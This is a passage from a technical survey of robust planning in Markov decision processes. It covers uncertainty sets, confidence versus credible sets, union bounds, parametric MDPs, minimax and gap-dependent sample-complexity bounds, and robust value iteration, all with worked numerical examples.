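- A *KL ball* contains the distributions $P$ for which the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\hat P$ from $P$ is small, which means that the data would not be too surprising under $P$. For a single probability, *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) gives the limit $\left[\ln(1/\delta) + \ln(e(1+n))\right]/n$ on this divergence. If a next state never occurs in 1,000 samples, its probability is then at most 0.011. With $S$ next states the limit grows roughly in proportion to $S$, so the ball's L1 width is again about $\sqrt{S/n}$. The order of the two distributions matters. If the ball uses the divergence of $P$ from $\hat P$ instead, it excludes every $P$ that gives any probability to an unseen next state, however large its radius.
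- A *Wasserstein ball* limits how much probability has to move and how far, so it needs a meaningful distance between states. It can include unseen states close to observed ones. With finitely many states its radius also shrinks like $\sqrt{S/n}$ at worst. If the states fill a region with $d$ dimensions and $d$ is at least 3, the radius shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, and with $d = 6$ it takes 64 times as many samples to halve it.
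- A *credible set* needs a prior distribution over the dynamics. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number per next state. The agent adds the observed counts to these numbers, and the result is the posterior. It then draws many candidate distributions from the posterior, measures their distances from the mean, and picks a radius that covers the required share of them. After 60 successes in 100 trips and a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for $p$ is about 0.50 to 0.69, while Hoeffding gives 0.46 to 0.74.

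A credible set also offers a different guarantee from a confidence set. A 95% confidence set contains the true dynamics for 95% of the datasets those dynamics could produce. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability given the agent's one dataset, so its guarantee is only as trustworthy as the prior. Unless the prior is informative, a credible set for all $S$ probabilities still generally has a radius of about $\sqrt{S/n}$.

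### Being right everywhere and at all times

If an agent has 10,000 intervals, each with a 5% chance of failure, 500 of them may be wrong, and planning for the worst case then guarantees nothing. The standard remedy is the *union bound*, which says that the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. If each of $m$ intervals fails with probability at most $\delta/m$, all of them hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, even if their errors are correlated. This makes the intervals wider, because $\ln(2/\delta)$ in the formula for their width becomes $\ln(2m/\delta)$.

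Time raises the same problem. An agent that recalculates a fixed-$\delta$ Hoeffding interval after every trip, forever, is certain to see it miss $p$ at some point. One solution gives the check at time $t$ a share of $\delta$ proportional to $1/t^2$, because these shares add up to a finite total. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022) does this together with a union bound over all states and actions, which makes the L1 radius grow with $\sqrt{\ln t}$ for a pair that the agent has stopped sampling. Another solution is an inequality that holds for all $n$ at once:

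$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{1+1/n}{2n}\ln\frac{\sqrt{1+n}}{\delta}}.$$

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) states a general form of this inequality, though as printed it lacks a factor of 2 that the formula above includes. The half-widths for $\delta = 0.05$ show what each kind of protection costs:

| $n$ | One interval, one check | 10,000 intervals, one check | One interval, every $n$ | 10,000 intervals, every $n$ |
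|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.480 | 0.859 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.254 | 0.164 | 0.271 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.029 |

Full protection roughly doubles the width, so the agent needs a little over four times as much data, a modest increase given that ten thousand statements must hold at once. If the dynamics also differ from step to step in an episode, the number of pairs rises by a factor of $H$. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) covers that case, and $H$ again enters only through a logarithm. Many algorithms also make fewer checks by recalculating a set only when the number of samples for some pair has doubled, or about 14 checks in the first 10,000 samples of a pair.

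### A valid bound from a set that misses the truth

The $\sqrt{S}$ factor enlarges the uncertainty set much more than the union bound does, and a robust agent does not always need it. Suppose the agent's uncertainty set for the uncertain route contains only $p = 0.45$. The true value, 0.6, is outside the set, but the forecast of 0.45 per trip is still a valid lower bound on the route's expected reward.

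The same holds in larger problems. Let $\hat v$ be the *robust value function*, the list of worst-case values that the agent has calculated for every state. Its forecasts are lower bounds if, for each state and the action the agent takes there,

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,\hat v(s') \;\le\; \sum_{s'} P^*(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat v(s'),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the uncertainty set for that pair and $P^*$ the true dynamics. To see why, let $M$ be the largest amount by which $\hat v$ overestimates the true value of any state. Under the inequality, the overestimate in a state is at most $\gamma$ times the average overestimate in the states that follow, so $M \le \gamma M$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $M$ cannot be positive.

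A confidence set satisfies the inequality for every conceivable value function at once, which is more than the agent needs. But an inequality for one fixed function does not apply to $\hat v$ if the data are random, because $\hat v$ depends on the data and is then random too. In the Bayesian view, the data and therefore $\hat v$ are fixed, and only the dynamics are uncertain. Russel and Petrik use this to build smaller sets, but they say that the approach does not work when a frequentist guarantee is required.

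Their conference poster gives a small example in which an agent moves from a start state to one of three states, worth 10, 5 and −1. The agent has observed these transitions 4, 6 and 1 times, so the plug-in estimate of the expected value is 6.27. With a uniform prior, the posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 5, 7 and 2. The goal is a lower bound on the expected value with 80% confidence.

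The usual method draws an L1 ball around the observed frequencies and takes the worst case inside it. With a radius of 0.8, the adversary can move a probability of 0.4. It moves all 0.36 from the best state and 0.04 from the middle state to the worst state, which lowers the forecast to 2.1. The other method calculates the forecast for each candidate distribution drawn from the posterior and takes the value that 80% of them exceed, which is 5.8 in the poster. The corresponding uncertainty set has a flat boundary and contains all distributions with a forecast of at least 5.8. It excludes dynamics that are bad for this value function but does not limit errors in other directions.

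The difference between the two bounds is smaller than the poster reports. A radius of about 0.4 covers 80% of the posterior and gives a bound of about 3.7. The value exceeded with 80% posterior probability is about 5.1. The poster gives the true value as 6.3, but its own probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 make it 5.3, so the printed bound of 5.8 would be too high. Both recalculated bounds are valid, and the value-shaped one is still much closer to the true value.

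In a full MDP, the set and the value function depend on each other. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, RSVF, starts with one guess at the value function and builds the smallest L1 ball that is pessimistic enough for it. It then solves the robust problem. If the ball is not pessimistic enough for the new value function, RSVF adds that function to a list and builds a ball that is pessimistic enough for every function on the list. After 100 rounds without success, it falls back on credible sets.

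One experiment tested RSVF at 95% confidence on a single transition to five states, with the true dynamics drawn from the prior. Bounds from Hoeffding sets and credible sets were never too high in 200 simulated datasets, so these methods were more cautious than necessary. The longer version of the paper reports that RSVF's bounds were too high about 5% of the time, as intended. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer works against a current, RSVF's bounds were clearly tighter than the others but still never too high, so they remained somewhat overcautious. The same was true in a model of a growing population, where an informative prior also made credible sets much better than Hoeffding sets. These experiments measured how far each bound was from the optimal return, not whether the tighter sets led to policies with smaller gaps.

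A follow-up, *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), adjusts the weights of the ball's directions while it solves for the policy, according to Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024). Their own paper, *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does not build an explicit set. At every step of value iteration, it calculates the one-step return under each posterior sample and keeps a low percentile, which is equivalent to using a value-shaped set. The paper also shows that a credible set must be larger than this one in at least one direction, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{S}$. At 95% confidence, the factor is about 1.9 for 5 states and 6.7 for 100.

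In their experiments, the 5th percentile of return on an inventory problem was 458 for their method, 370 for an ordinary L1 credible set and 0 for Hoeffding sets. On a pest-control problem with 50 states, where returns are negative, the figures were −4,577, −6,013 and −9,127. The gain on RiverSwim was within the margin of error, and one other baseline did slightly better on the inventory problem. They evaluated the policies on models drawn from the posterior, so the results depend on the posterior being right.

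### Sharing data through known structure

So far, the dynamics of each state-action pair have been estimated only from that pair's own samples. Often the same unknown quantity affects many pairs, so a sample from one also gives information about the others. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses *parametric MDPs*, in which every transition probability is a known function of a few unknown parameters. In one example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a message arrives is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where the rover's position determines $v_1$ and $v_2$, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the unknown reliabilities of the channels.

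The method first pools the counts of all transitions with the same formula. If 100 pairs with 100 samples each share a probability, the agent has 10,000 samples of it, and the interval is ten times narrower than for one pair. The method then calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution, for each formula, and divides $\delta$ among the different formulas instead of among all transitions. Finally, it keeps only the parameter values that satisfy all the intervals. Suppose one action succeeds with probability $\theta$ and another with probability $1-\theta$, and the data give an interval from 0.4 to 0.7 for both. Treated separately, the intervals would let an adversary set both probabilities to 0.7, but together they imply that $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.6.

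Finding the best robust policy for the combined region is NP-hard in general, because the adversary's choices in different states are linked. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore solve easier problems with slightly larger sets. In their best compromise, they calculate the smallest and largest values each formula can take in the region and use them as the endpoints of new, tighter intervals.

They simulated 100,000 trajectories with random actions on six kinds of problem and built the sets at 99.9% confidence. For the policy that is truly optimal, they calculated the difference between its best-case and worst-case value and divided it by its true value:

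| Problem | States | Unknown parameters | Pooled intervals only | Tightened intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 294,458 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Betting game | 93,825 | 2 | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Customer engagement | 19,994 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Mars rover | 1,749,083 | 6 | 1.42 | 0.06 |
| Underwater glider | 4,757 | 4 | 464 | 0.01 |
| Two parallel betting games | 21,006 | 3 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

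The comparison is demanding because the baseline already pools the counts. The glider's number is huge because the worst-case travel time was 35,254 steps with pooled intervals and about 76 with tightened ones. One result for a smaller glider problem cannot be right, because the tightened set is contained in the pooled set, yet its range of 58.8 to 59.1 lies below the pooled range, which begins at 62.3. The method did not finish within two hours on the largest betting problem, which has 185,209 different formulas. When the agents collected their own data, on smaller problems, those that used the structure needed up to ten times fewer trajectories to certify the same performance.

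If a state consists of several components that evolve independently, the agent can learn each one separately. With three components that take ten values each, it has to estimate 30 probabilities per action instead of 1,000. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that the union bound also covers fewer transitions, so each interval gets a larger share of $\delta$. An agent can also start with a finite list of candidate models and rule them out one by one, as in *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025).

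### What stops the narrowing

If the agent has never tried an action in some state, every distribution over next states remains possible, and the interval for each next state's probability runs from 0 to 1. Data from other state-action pairs do not help unless a known structure connects the pairs. Some researchers assume that a next state missing from the data is impossible, as Russel and Petrik did for the Hoeffding sets in their experiments. This makes the sets smaller, but the guarantee no longer holds, because a possible next state can be missing by chance. A next state with probability 0.01 is missing from 100 samples 37% of the time.

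Changing dynamics are more dangerous, because the set keeps narrowing while its centre is wrong. Suppose $p$ is 0.6 for 1,000 trips and 0.4 for the next 1,000. The estimate is then about 0.5 with a half-width of 0.03, so the interval excludes both 0.6 and 0.4. An agent can discard all but the latest 1,000 trips, but then the half-width never falls below 0.043. The linearly updating intervals of Suilen and colleagues involve a similar compromise, because they cap the weight of old data.

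A wrong model class does the same kind of damage. In parametric MDPs the error can sometimes be detected, because the intervals may contradict each other. If the formulas are right, the chance that no parameter values satisfy all the intervals is at most $\delta$, so finding none is evidence that the formulas are wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues then return to the original intervals. But pooling can hide an error from this check. Suppose the model gives two actions the same success probability, but one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 60%. After 10,000 samples of each, the pooled interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.56. It contains neither probability, and there is no other interval to contradict it.

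## How fast model error, and with it lost reward, can shrink

The suboptimality gap is the reward an agent loses by being wrong about the dynamics, and the radius of an uncertainty set measures how wrong it may be. The link between them is easiest to see when a simulator supplies $n$ samples of every state-action pair. The agent calculates the empirical distributions $\hat P$ from these samples and follows the plug-in policy $\hat\pi$.

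### From one-step errors to lost reward

Any policy $\pi$ has a true value $V^\pi$ and a forecast value $\hat V^\pi$, which is what it would earn if $\hat P$ were correct. The true value satisfies $V^\pi = r_\pi + \gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, and the forecast satisfies the same equation with $\hat P_\pi$ in place of $P_\pi$. Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

$$\hat V^\pi - V^\pi = \gamma(\hat P_\pi - P_\pi)V^\pi + \gamma \hat P_\pi\left(\hat V^\pi - V^\pi\right).$$

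The first term on the right is the error from using the wrong dynamics for one step and the true dynamics afterwards. The second is the original difference again, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself over and over yields the *simulation lemma*:

$$\hat V^\pi - V^\pi = \gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \hat P_\pi^t\,(\hat P_\pi - P_\pi)V^\pi.$$

The total forecast error is therefore the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the trajectory. The lemma also holds with the true and estimated dynamics swapped on the right-hand side and the sign changed.

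Grand-Clément's problem with the good state and the bad state illustrates the sum. The better action leads to the good state with probability 0.6, and its true value at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 2.84. Suppose the agent estimates this probability as 0.65. The good state is worth 1 more than the bad one, so each visit to the start adds a one-step error of 0.05. The agent returns to the start every second step, so the weights on these errors are $0.9\,(1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \cdots)$, which add up to 4.74. The agent therefore overestimates the action's value by $4.74 \times 0.05 = 0.24$, which agrees with solving the problem directly.

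A bound for any MDP has to allow for worse cases. If $\hat P$ is within an L1 distance $\psi$ of the truth for every pair, at most $\psi/2$ of the probability is in the wrong place, and misplacing it changes the value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ per unit. Summing over time gives

$$\left|\hat V^\pi - V^\pi\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,\psi}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The gap of the plug-in policy splits into three differences:

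$$V^* - V^{\hat\pi} = \left(V^* - \hat V^{\pi^*}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi}\right).$$

The middle term is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the estimated dynamics. The agent can therefore lose reward only by underestimating the value of the optimal policy or overestimating the value of its own. The bound applies to both errors, so the gap is at most $\gamma\psi/(1-\gamma)^2$.

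The robust policy satisfies the same bound. If the true dynamics are in the set, its true value is at least its worst-case value, which is at least the worst-case value of the optimal policy. The true dynamics and the adversary's choice both lie within $\psi$ of $\hat P$, so they are at most $2\psi$ apart, and the lemma again gives the bound $\gamma\psi/(1-\gamma)^2$.

The bound is weak in practice. Suppose there are 20 states and 5 actions, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With the L1 radius of the previous section and $\delta$ divided among the 100 pairs, $\psi$ is 0.207 and the gap is at most 18.6. No policy can have a gap above 10, so the bound is useless at this sample size. It falls below 10 at about 3,500 samples per pair and below 1 at about 350,000. In general, guaranteeing a gap of $\varepsilon$ through this bound requires a total number of samples of order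 $S^2A/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$, which is more than necessary by a factor of $S/(1-\gamma)$.

### Removing the factor S

An agent can plan well even with a poor estimate of the dynamics. Suppose an action leads to 1,000 equally likely next states, half worth 0 and half worth 1. After 1,000 samples, many of these states have not appeared, and the L1 error of $\hat P$ is about 0.74 on average. But the estimate of the average next-state value is off by only about 0.016, because errors at individual states mostly cancel. The L1 bound on this error is 0.37, because it must hold even for a value function chosen adversarially after seeing the sample.

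The first of the two errors does not need this guard, because the optimal value function $V^*$ does not depend on the data. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to $V^*$ directly, and the factor $S$ disappears. In the 20-state example, the agent underestimates the optimal policy's value by at most 5.8.

The error in the agent's estimate of its own policy's value is harder to bound, because the estimated optimal values $\hat V^*$ depend on the same samples as $\hat P$. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, break this dependence one state at a time. They replace a state $s$ with one that the agent never leaves and that has a fixed value $u$. The other values then no longer depend on the samples taken in $s$, so Hoeffding's or Bernstein's inequality applies to those samples. If $u$ equals $\hat V^*(s)$, the replacement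 changes no values. The value $\hat V^*(s)$ is not known in advance, but changing $u$ changes every value by at most the same amount, so a fine grid of candidates is enough. A union bound over a grid of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ points increases the number of samples needed by only a logarithmic factor, whereas a union bound over all groups of next states increases it by a factor of $S$.

### Removing a factor of the horizon

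Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the next state could be worth anything from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every step. Let $\sigma_t$ be the standard deviation of the next state's value at step $t$. With $n$ samples, the one-step error is about $\sigma_t/\sqrt n$, so the total error depends on the sum of $\gamma^t\sigma_t$. Each $\sigma_t$ can be at most half the range, $1/(2(1-\gamma))$. If all of them were that large, the sum would be 50 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 5,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

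They cannot all be that large, because the one-step variances add up to the variance of the return:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{return}) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{2(t+1)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma_t^2\right].$$

The return has a limited range too, and an agent whose whole future is at stake at one step has less left to lose at the next. This caps the sum of the variances, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the cap into

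$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t] \le \sqrt{\frac{1+\gamma}{4(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

The right-hand side is 22 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 705 for $\gamma = 0.99$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum is about a seventh of 5,000, so the agent needs about one-fiftieth as many samples.

Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this argument to the problem. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's and found that a total of order

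$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples is enough, apart from a logarithm. Earlier work had left a wide range. The best upper bound for finding a good policy grew like $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ and the best lower bound like $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, a factor of $10^8$ apart at $\gamma = 0.99$. One reason for the sixth power was a conversion from values to policies. An agent that estimates every action's value to within $e$ and picks the best-looking action can lose up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$, because it may repeat its mistake at every step.

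### Thirteen years of smaller print

Azar and colleagues proved their result for estimating values, but it covered finding a policy only for small gaps. Agarwal and colleagues extended the range with their replacement states, though their proof still required $n$ to exceed about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. The proof bounds the agent's error by an expression that contains the error itself, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with $n$, so it gives no useful bound when that factor is 1 or more. In the 20-state example, with their constants, this happens below about 7,800 samples per pair.

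Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that two modified planners avoid this requirement. One of them adds a tiny random amount to every reward, which breaks near-ties and makes one policy clearly the best under the estimated dynamics. The proof can then track that policy while changing one state at a time. For episodic problems with different dynamics at every step, the plug-in policy worked without modification, using a total of order $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) then showed that the discounted problem does not need the random rewards either, though the bound has larger logarithmic factors. In November 2026, Zurek and Chen's *Bellman Residual Bracketing* removed the excess logarithms as well.

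| Work | Largest gap covered | With γ = 0.99, S = 1,000 | Logarithmic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | $1/\sqrt{(1-\gamma)S}$ | 0.3 | $\ln(SA/\delta)$ |
| Agarwal and colleagues | $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ | 10 | $\ln(SA/((1-\gamma)\delta))$ |
| Li and colleagues | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 100 | $\ln(SA/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon\delta))$ |
| Zurek and Chen, 2024 | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 100 | $\ln^3(SA/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon\delta))$ |
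| Zurek and Chen, 2026 | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 100 | $\ln(SA/\delta)$ |

The table leaves out constant factors. The largest possible gap at $\gamma = 0.99$ is 100, so the last three results cover every case.

The newest proof replaces the grid of candidate values with two points. Raising a candidate value $u$ by 1 raises the right-hand side of the state's own value equation by at most $\gamma$, so $u$ minus the right-hand side increases with $u$ and is zero only at the value the agent calculates. If this difference is negative at one point and positive at the other, the calculated value lies between them. Neither point depends on the samples in question, so the union bound covers only two checks, whatever the horizon. For 100 pairs, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the old grid of 10,000 points raises the logarithm from 7.6 to 16.8, which more than doubles the number of samples needed.

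### A limit that no agent can beat

The rate $1/\sqrt n$ appears in all these bounds, and the two-route problem shows why no cleverer agent can avoid it. Imagine two worlds, one with $p = 0.5 + \Delta$ and one with $p = 0.5 - \Delta$. The agent sees $n$ trips on the uncertain route and then commits. Choosing the wrong route costs it $\Delta$ per trip in either world. Let $x_+$ and $x_-$ be the probabilities that it chooses the uncertain route in the first and the second world. The average of its two expected gaps is

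$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\left[(1 - x_+) + x_-\right] = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left[1 - (x_+ - x_-)\right].$$

To do well in both worlds the agent must behave differently in them, and only the data can tell it which one it is in. The difference $x_+ - x_-$ cannot exceed the *total variation distance* between the two distributions of the data, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence adds up over independent trips to about $8n\Delta^2$, so the distance is at most about $2\Delta\sqrt n$. With $\Delta = 1/(4\sqrt n)$ it is at most about one half, and the average gap is at least

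$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\cdot\frac12 = \frac{1}{16\sqrt n}.$$

In at least one of the two worlds, the agent loses at least that much. With 100 trips, the worlds have $p = 0.525$ and $p = 0.475$, and every agent has an expected gap of at least 0.00625 in one of them.

The plug-in agent comes close to this limit. Its expected gap is $\Delta$ times the chance that it chooses the wrong route. This gap is largest when $\Delta$ is about $0.376/\sqrt n$, where it reaches about $0.085/\sqrt n$. No agent can achieve a smaller worst-case gap, because when two worlds are equally likely and equally far from 0.5, the best rule is to take the uncertain route if it gave a reward on more than half the trips, which is what the plug-in agent does. Theorists call this smallest achievable worst-case gap the *minimax* value.

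The robust agent's worst expected gap shrinks at the same rate as the plug-in agent's, but with a larger constant. With 95% Hoeffding intervals, the robust agent leaves the safe route only when $\hat p$ exceeds 0.5 by $1.36/\sqrt n$. Its worst expected gap is about $0.77/\sqrt n$, nine times the plug-in agent's. In return, it almost never takes the uncertain route when that route is worse.

Longer horizons raise the limit. Azar and colleagues built their hard cases from states that tend to lead back to themselves. Suppose a state pays 1 per step and the agent stays there with probability $q$; otherwise it falls into a state that pays nothing, forever. The value is $1/(1-\gamma q)$. With $q$ near $\gamma$, the estimate of $q$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)/n}$, and a small change in $q$ changes the value about $1/(4(1-\gamma)^2)$ times as much. The product is

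$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^3 n}},$$

which has the same dependence on the horizon as the upper bound. With 1,000 samples, one standard error in $q$ is worth about 0.24 of reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 7.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Zurek and Chen's version has $S-1$ such states. In each, a default action has a slightly better $q$ than the others, except that one hidden action in one of the states is better still. The agent has to test every state-action pair because any of them could be the hidden one, which explains the factor $SA$. The logarithm comes from the number of pairs that could look good by luck. Among 100 useless actions, the luckiest will typically look about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, and the agent has to distinguish the hidden action from it.

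### One fixed problem is easier than the worst one

In the two-route argument the hard value of $p$ moves towards 0.5 as $n$ grows. A benchmark stays the same, and then the lower bound does not apply. At $p = 0.6$ the plug-in agent goes wrong only if at most half of its trips pay, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le 0.1\,e^{-2n(0.1)^2} = 0.1\,e^{-0.02n}.$$

The exact figures are lower still:

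| Trips $n$ | Hardest $p$ above 0.5 | Plug-in gap there | Plug-in gap at $p = 0.6$ | Robust gap at $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.099 |
| 99 | 0.54 | 0.0085 | 0.0021 | 0.080 |
| 999 | 0.51 | 0.0027 | about $10^{-11}$ | 0.00001 |

With 9 trips, $p = 0.6$ is almost the hardest case, but with 999 trips it is trivial for the plug-in agent, even though the standard error of $\hat p$ is still 0.015. Model error keeps shrinking at the usual rate, but it reduces reward only if it changes a decision. The robust agent's gap also falls exponentially, but only once its interval is narrow enough to lie above 0.5.

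A *gap-dependent* rate takes this into account. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The *action gap* is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, the price of one mistake, and it equals 0.1 for the safe route at $p = 0.6$. If an agent knows every $Q^*(s,a)$ to within less than half of the smallest nonzero action gap $g$, the action that looks best in each state is truly optimal, and the suboptimality gap is exactly zero. Zurek and Chen's theorem also bounds the error of the estimated $Q^*$. Solving it for the failure probability shows that the plug-in policy is suboptimal with probability at most

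$$16\,SA\,\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\gamma)^3 g^2 n}{5476}\right).$$

The constant is far too pessimistic to predict an experiment, but in any finite MDP the plug-in agent's expected gap eventually falls exponentially.

How soon that happens depends on the smallest action gaps. An MDP with many states usually has both large and small gaps. The agent stops losing reward on the large ones after a few samples. Those near zero take far longer, though each mistake there loses little reward. Suppose an agent faces many separate two-route problems, with $p$ spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and has $n$ trips in each. Its average gap to the oracle is about $0.6/n$ once $n$ exceeds a hundred or so. Measured curves therefore often fall faster than $1/\sqrt n$ without contradicting the lower bound. In linear control the loss also shrinks like $1/n$, but because the objective is flat near the optimal action.

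A *margin condition* limits how often the agent meets states with tiny nonzero action gaps. *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the first guarantees for fixed datasets that improve on $1/\sqrt n$. Under a margin condition, the lost reward shrinks like the estimation error raised to a power greater than 1. Strong margin conditions generally hold in MDPs with finitely many states, and in a simulated example the measured rates almost exactly matched the predicted ones. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives both upper and lower bounds that depend on the action gaps.

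A problem can also be easy because a simple policy is nearly optimal. For average rewards, the span (the extra total reward from starting in the best state instead of the worst) plays the role of one horizon factor. In 2025 Zurek and Chen gave an algorithm that penalises estimated policies with a large span, and it needs roughly

$$SA\,\min_\pi \frac{\text{span}(\pi)}{(\varepsilon - \text{loss}(\pi))^2}$$

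samples, where $\text{loss}(\pi)$ is how far the average reward of $\pi$ falls short of the optimum and the minimum covers policies that lose less than $\varepsilon$. Suppose the optimal policy has a span of 100 and another policy with a span of 1 loses only $\varepsilon/2$. The algorithm then needs about $4/\varepsilon^2$ samples per pair instead of $100/\varepsilon^2$, and it does not have to know that the simple policy exists.

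### Constants and other open points

For an agent that samples every pair a fixed number of times, Zurek and Chen's upper and lower bounds of 2026 now match in $S$, $A$, $\gamma$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The constants are still far apart. Their upper bound on the gap is

$$37\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3 n}}.$$

In the 20-state example with $n = 1{,}000$, this bound is 119, compared with 18.6 for the simple bound. Both shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the simple bound is smaller in this problem at any sample size. The sharper theorem is tighter for larger problems. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, it needs about one-seventh as many samples.

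The lower bound is just as loose. For a gap of 0.1 in an MDP with 20 states, 5 actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, it is about 8 samples per pair, while the upper bound is 1.4 billion and the simple bound is 35 million. Eight samples are too few, because an error of one standard error in $q$ in the state that leads back to itself then changes the value by more than 2. Simulating a particular problem will tell an experimenter more about how much data it needs than either theorem will.

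It is also unclear how much an agent gains by choosing where to sample next as results come in. Zurek and Chen's lower bound does not cover such agents, and the older lower bounds that do cover them have $\ln(1/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(SA/\delta)$. The possible saving is modest, a factor of about 2.5 for 100 state-action pairs and $\delta = 0.05$. Azar and colleagues claimed a lower bound with the larger logarithm for value estimation by these agents, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof. The proof assumes that samples from other pairs cannot improve the estimate for a given pair, although in the hard cases one unknown number affects several pairs. It also treats errors at different pairs as independent given the sample counts, which can be false when earlier results determine those counts.

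For average rewards, the minimax number of samples is now of order $SA \times \text{span} \times \ln(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ when the span is at least 1. The algorithm that achieves it requires a good bound on the span as input. Choosing the discount factor from the data instead would add a term of order $\ln\ln n$, and Zurek and Chen do not know whether that term is avoidable. The plug-in policy without discounting does not require a bound on the span, but its guarantee depends on the *diameter*, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. The diameter is never smaller than the span and can be much larger. The constants have improved. With ten states, two actions, a span of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the new theorem requires about $5 \times 10^8$ samples per pair, compared with $5 \times 10^{18}$ for the stopping rule with a certificate, but it provides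 no certificate.

All these results compare the agent with an oracle in the true environment. The rates can differ when the benchmark is instead a robust policy for an uncertainty set of fixed size. However, *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) recovers the usual sample complexity of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ when the set is small enough.

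## Robust planning on a fixed dataset

The rates so far are for a simulator that supplies the same number of samples of every state-action pair. In a fixed dataset, some pairs may occur thousands of times and others never.

### Robust value iteration

The agent first draws an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ around the empirical distribution of each pair, wide where it has few samples. For a pair with no samples, the set contains every distribution. The agent then runs value iteration against an imagined adversary. Given the current guesses $V$ at the values of the states, the adversary picks the distribution in each set with the lowest expected next value, and the agent picks the best action in view of that:

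$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\right\}.$$

For an L1 ball of radius $\psi$, computing the inner minimum takes about $S\log S$ operations. The adversary sorts the next states by value and moves a probability of $\psi/2$ from the best ones to the worst one. As in ordinary value iteration, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a single function, the robust value function $\hat v$. The agent ends up with a policy that takes the maximising action in every state and a *promised value*, which is $\hat v$ at the starting state. This is what the policy would earn under the worst dynamics in the set.

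Grand-Clément's problem with the good and the bad state illustrates the steps. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the data put the better action's probability of reaching the good state between 0.55 and 0.65, and the other action's between 0.35 and 0.45. The good state is always worth 1 more than the bad one, so the adversary picks 0.55 and 0.35, and the agent takes the better action. If all values start at zero, the start state's value rises to 0.50 on the second pass, 0.90 on the fourth and 1.22 on the sixth, and converges to 2.61. The policy's true value is 2.84, so the agent underestimates it, but its gap is zero because it chose the optimal action.

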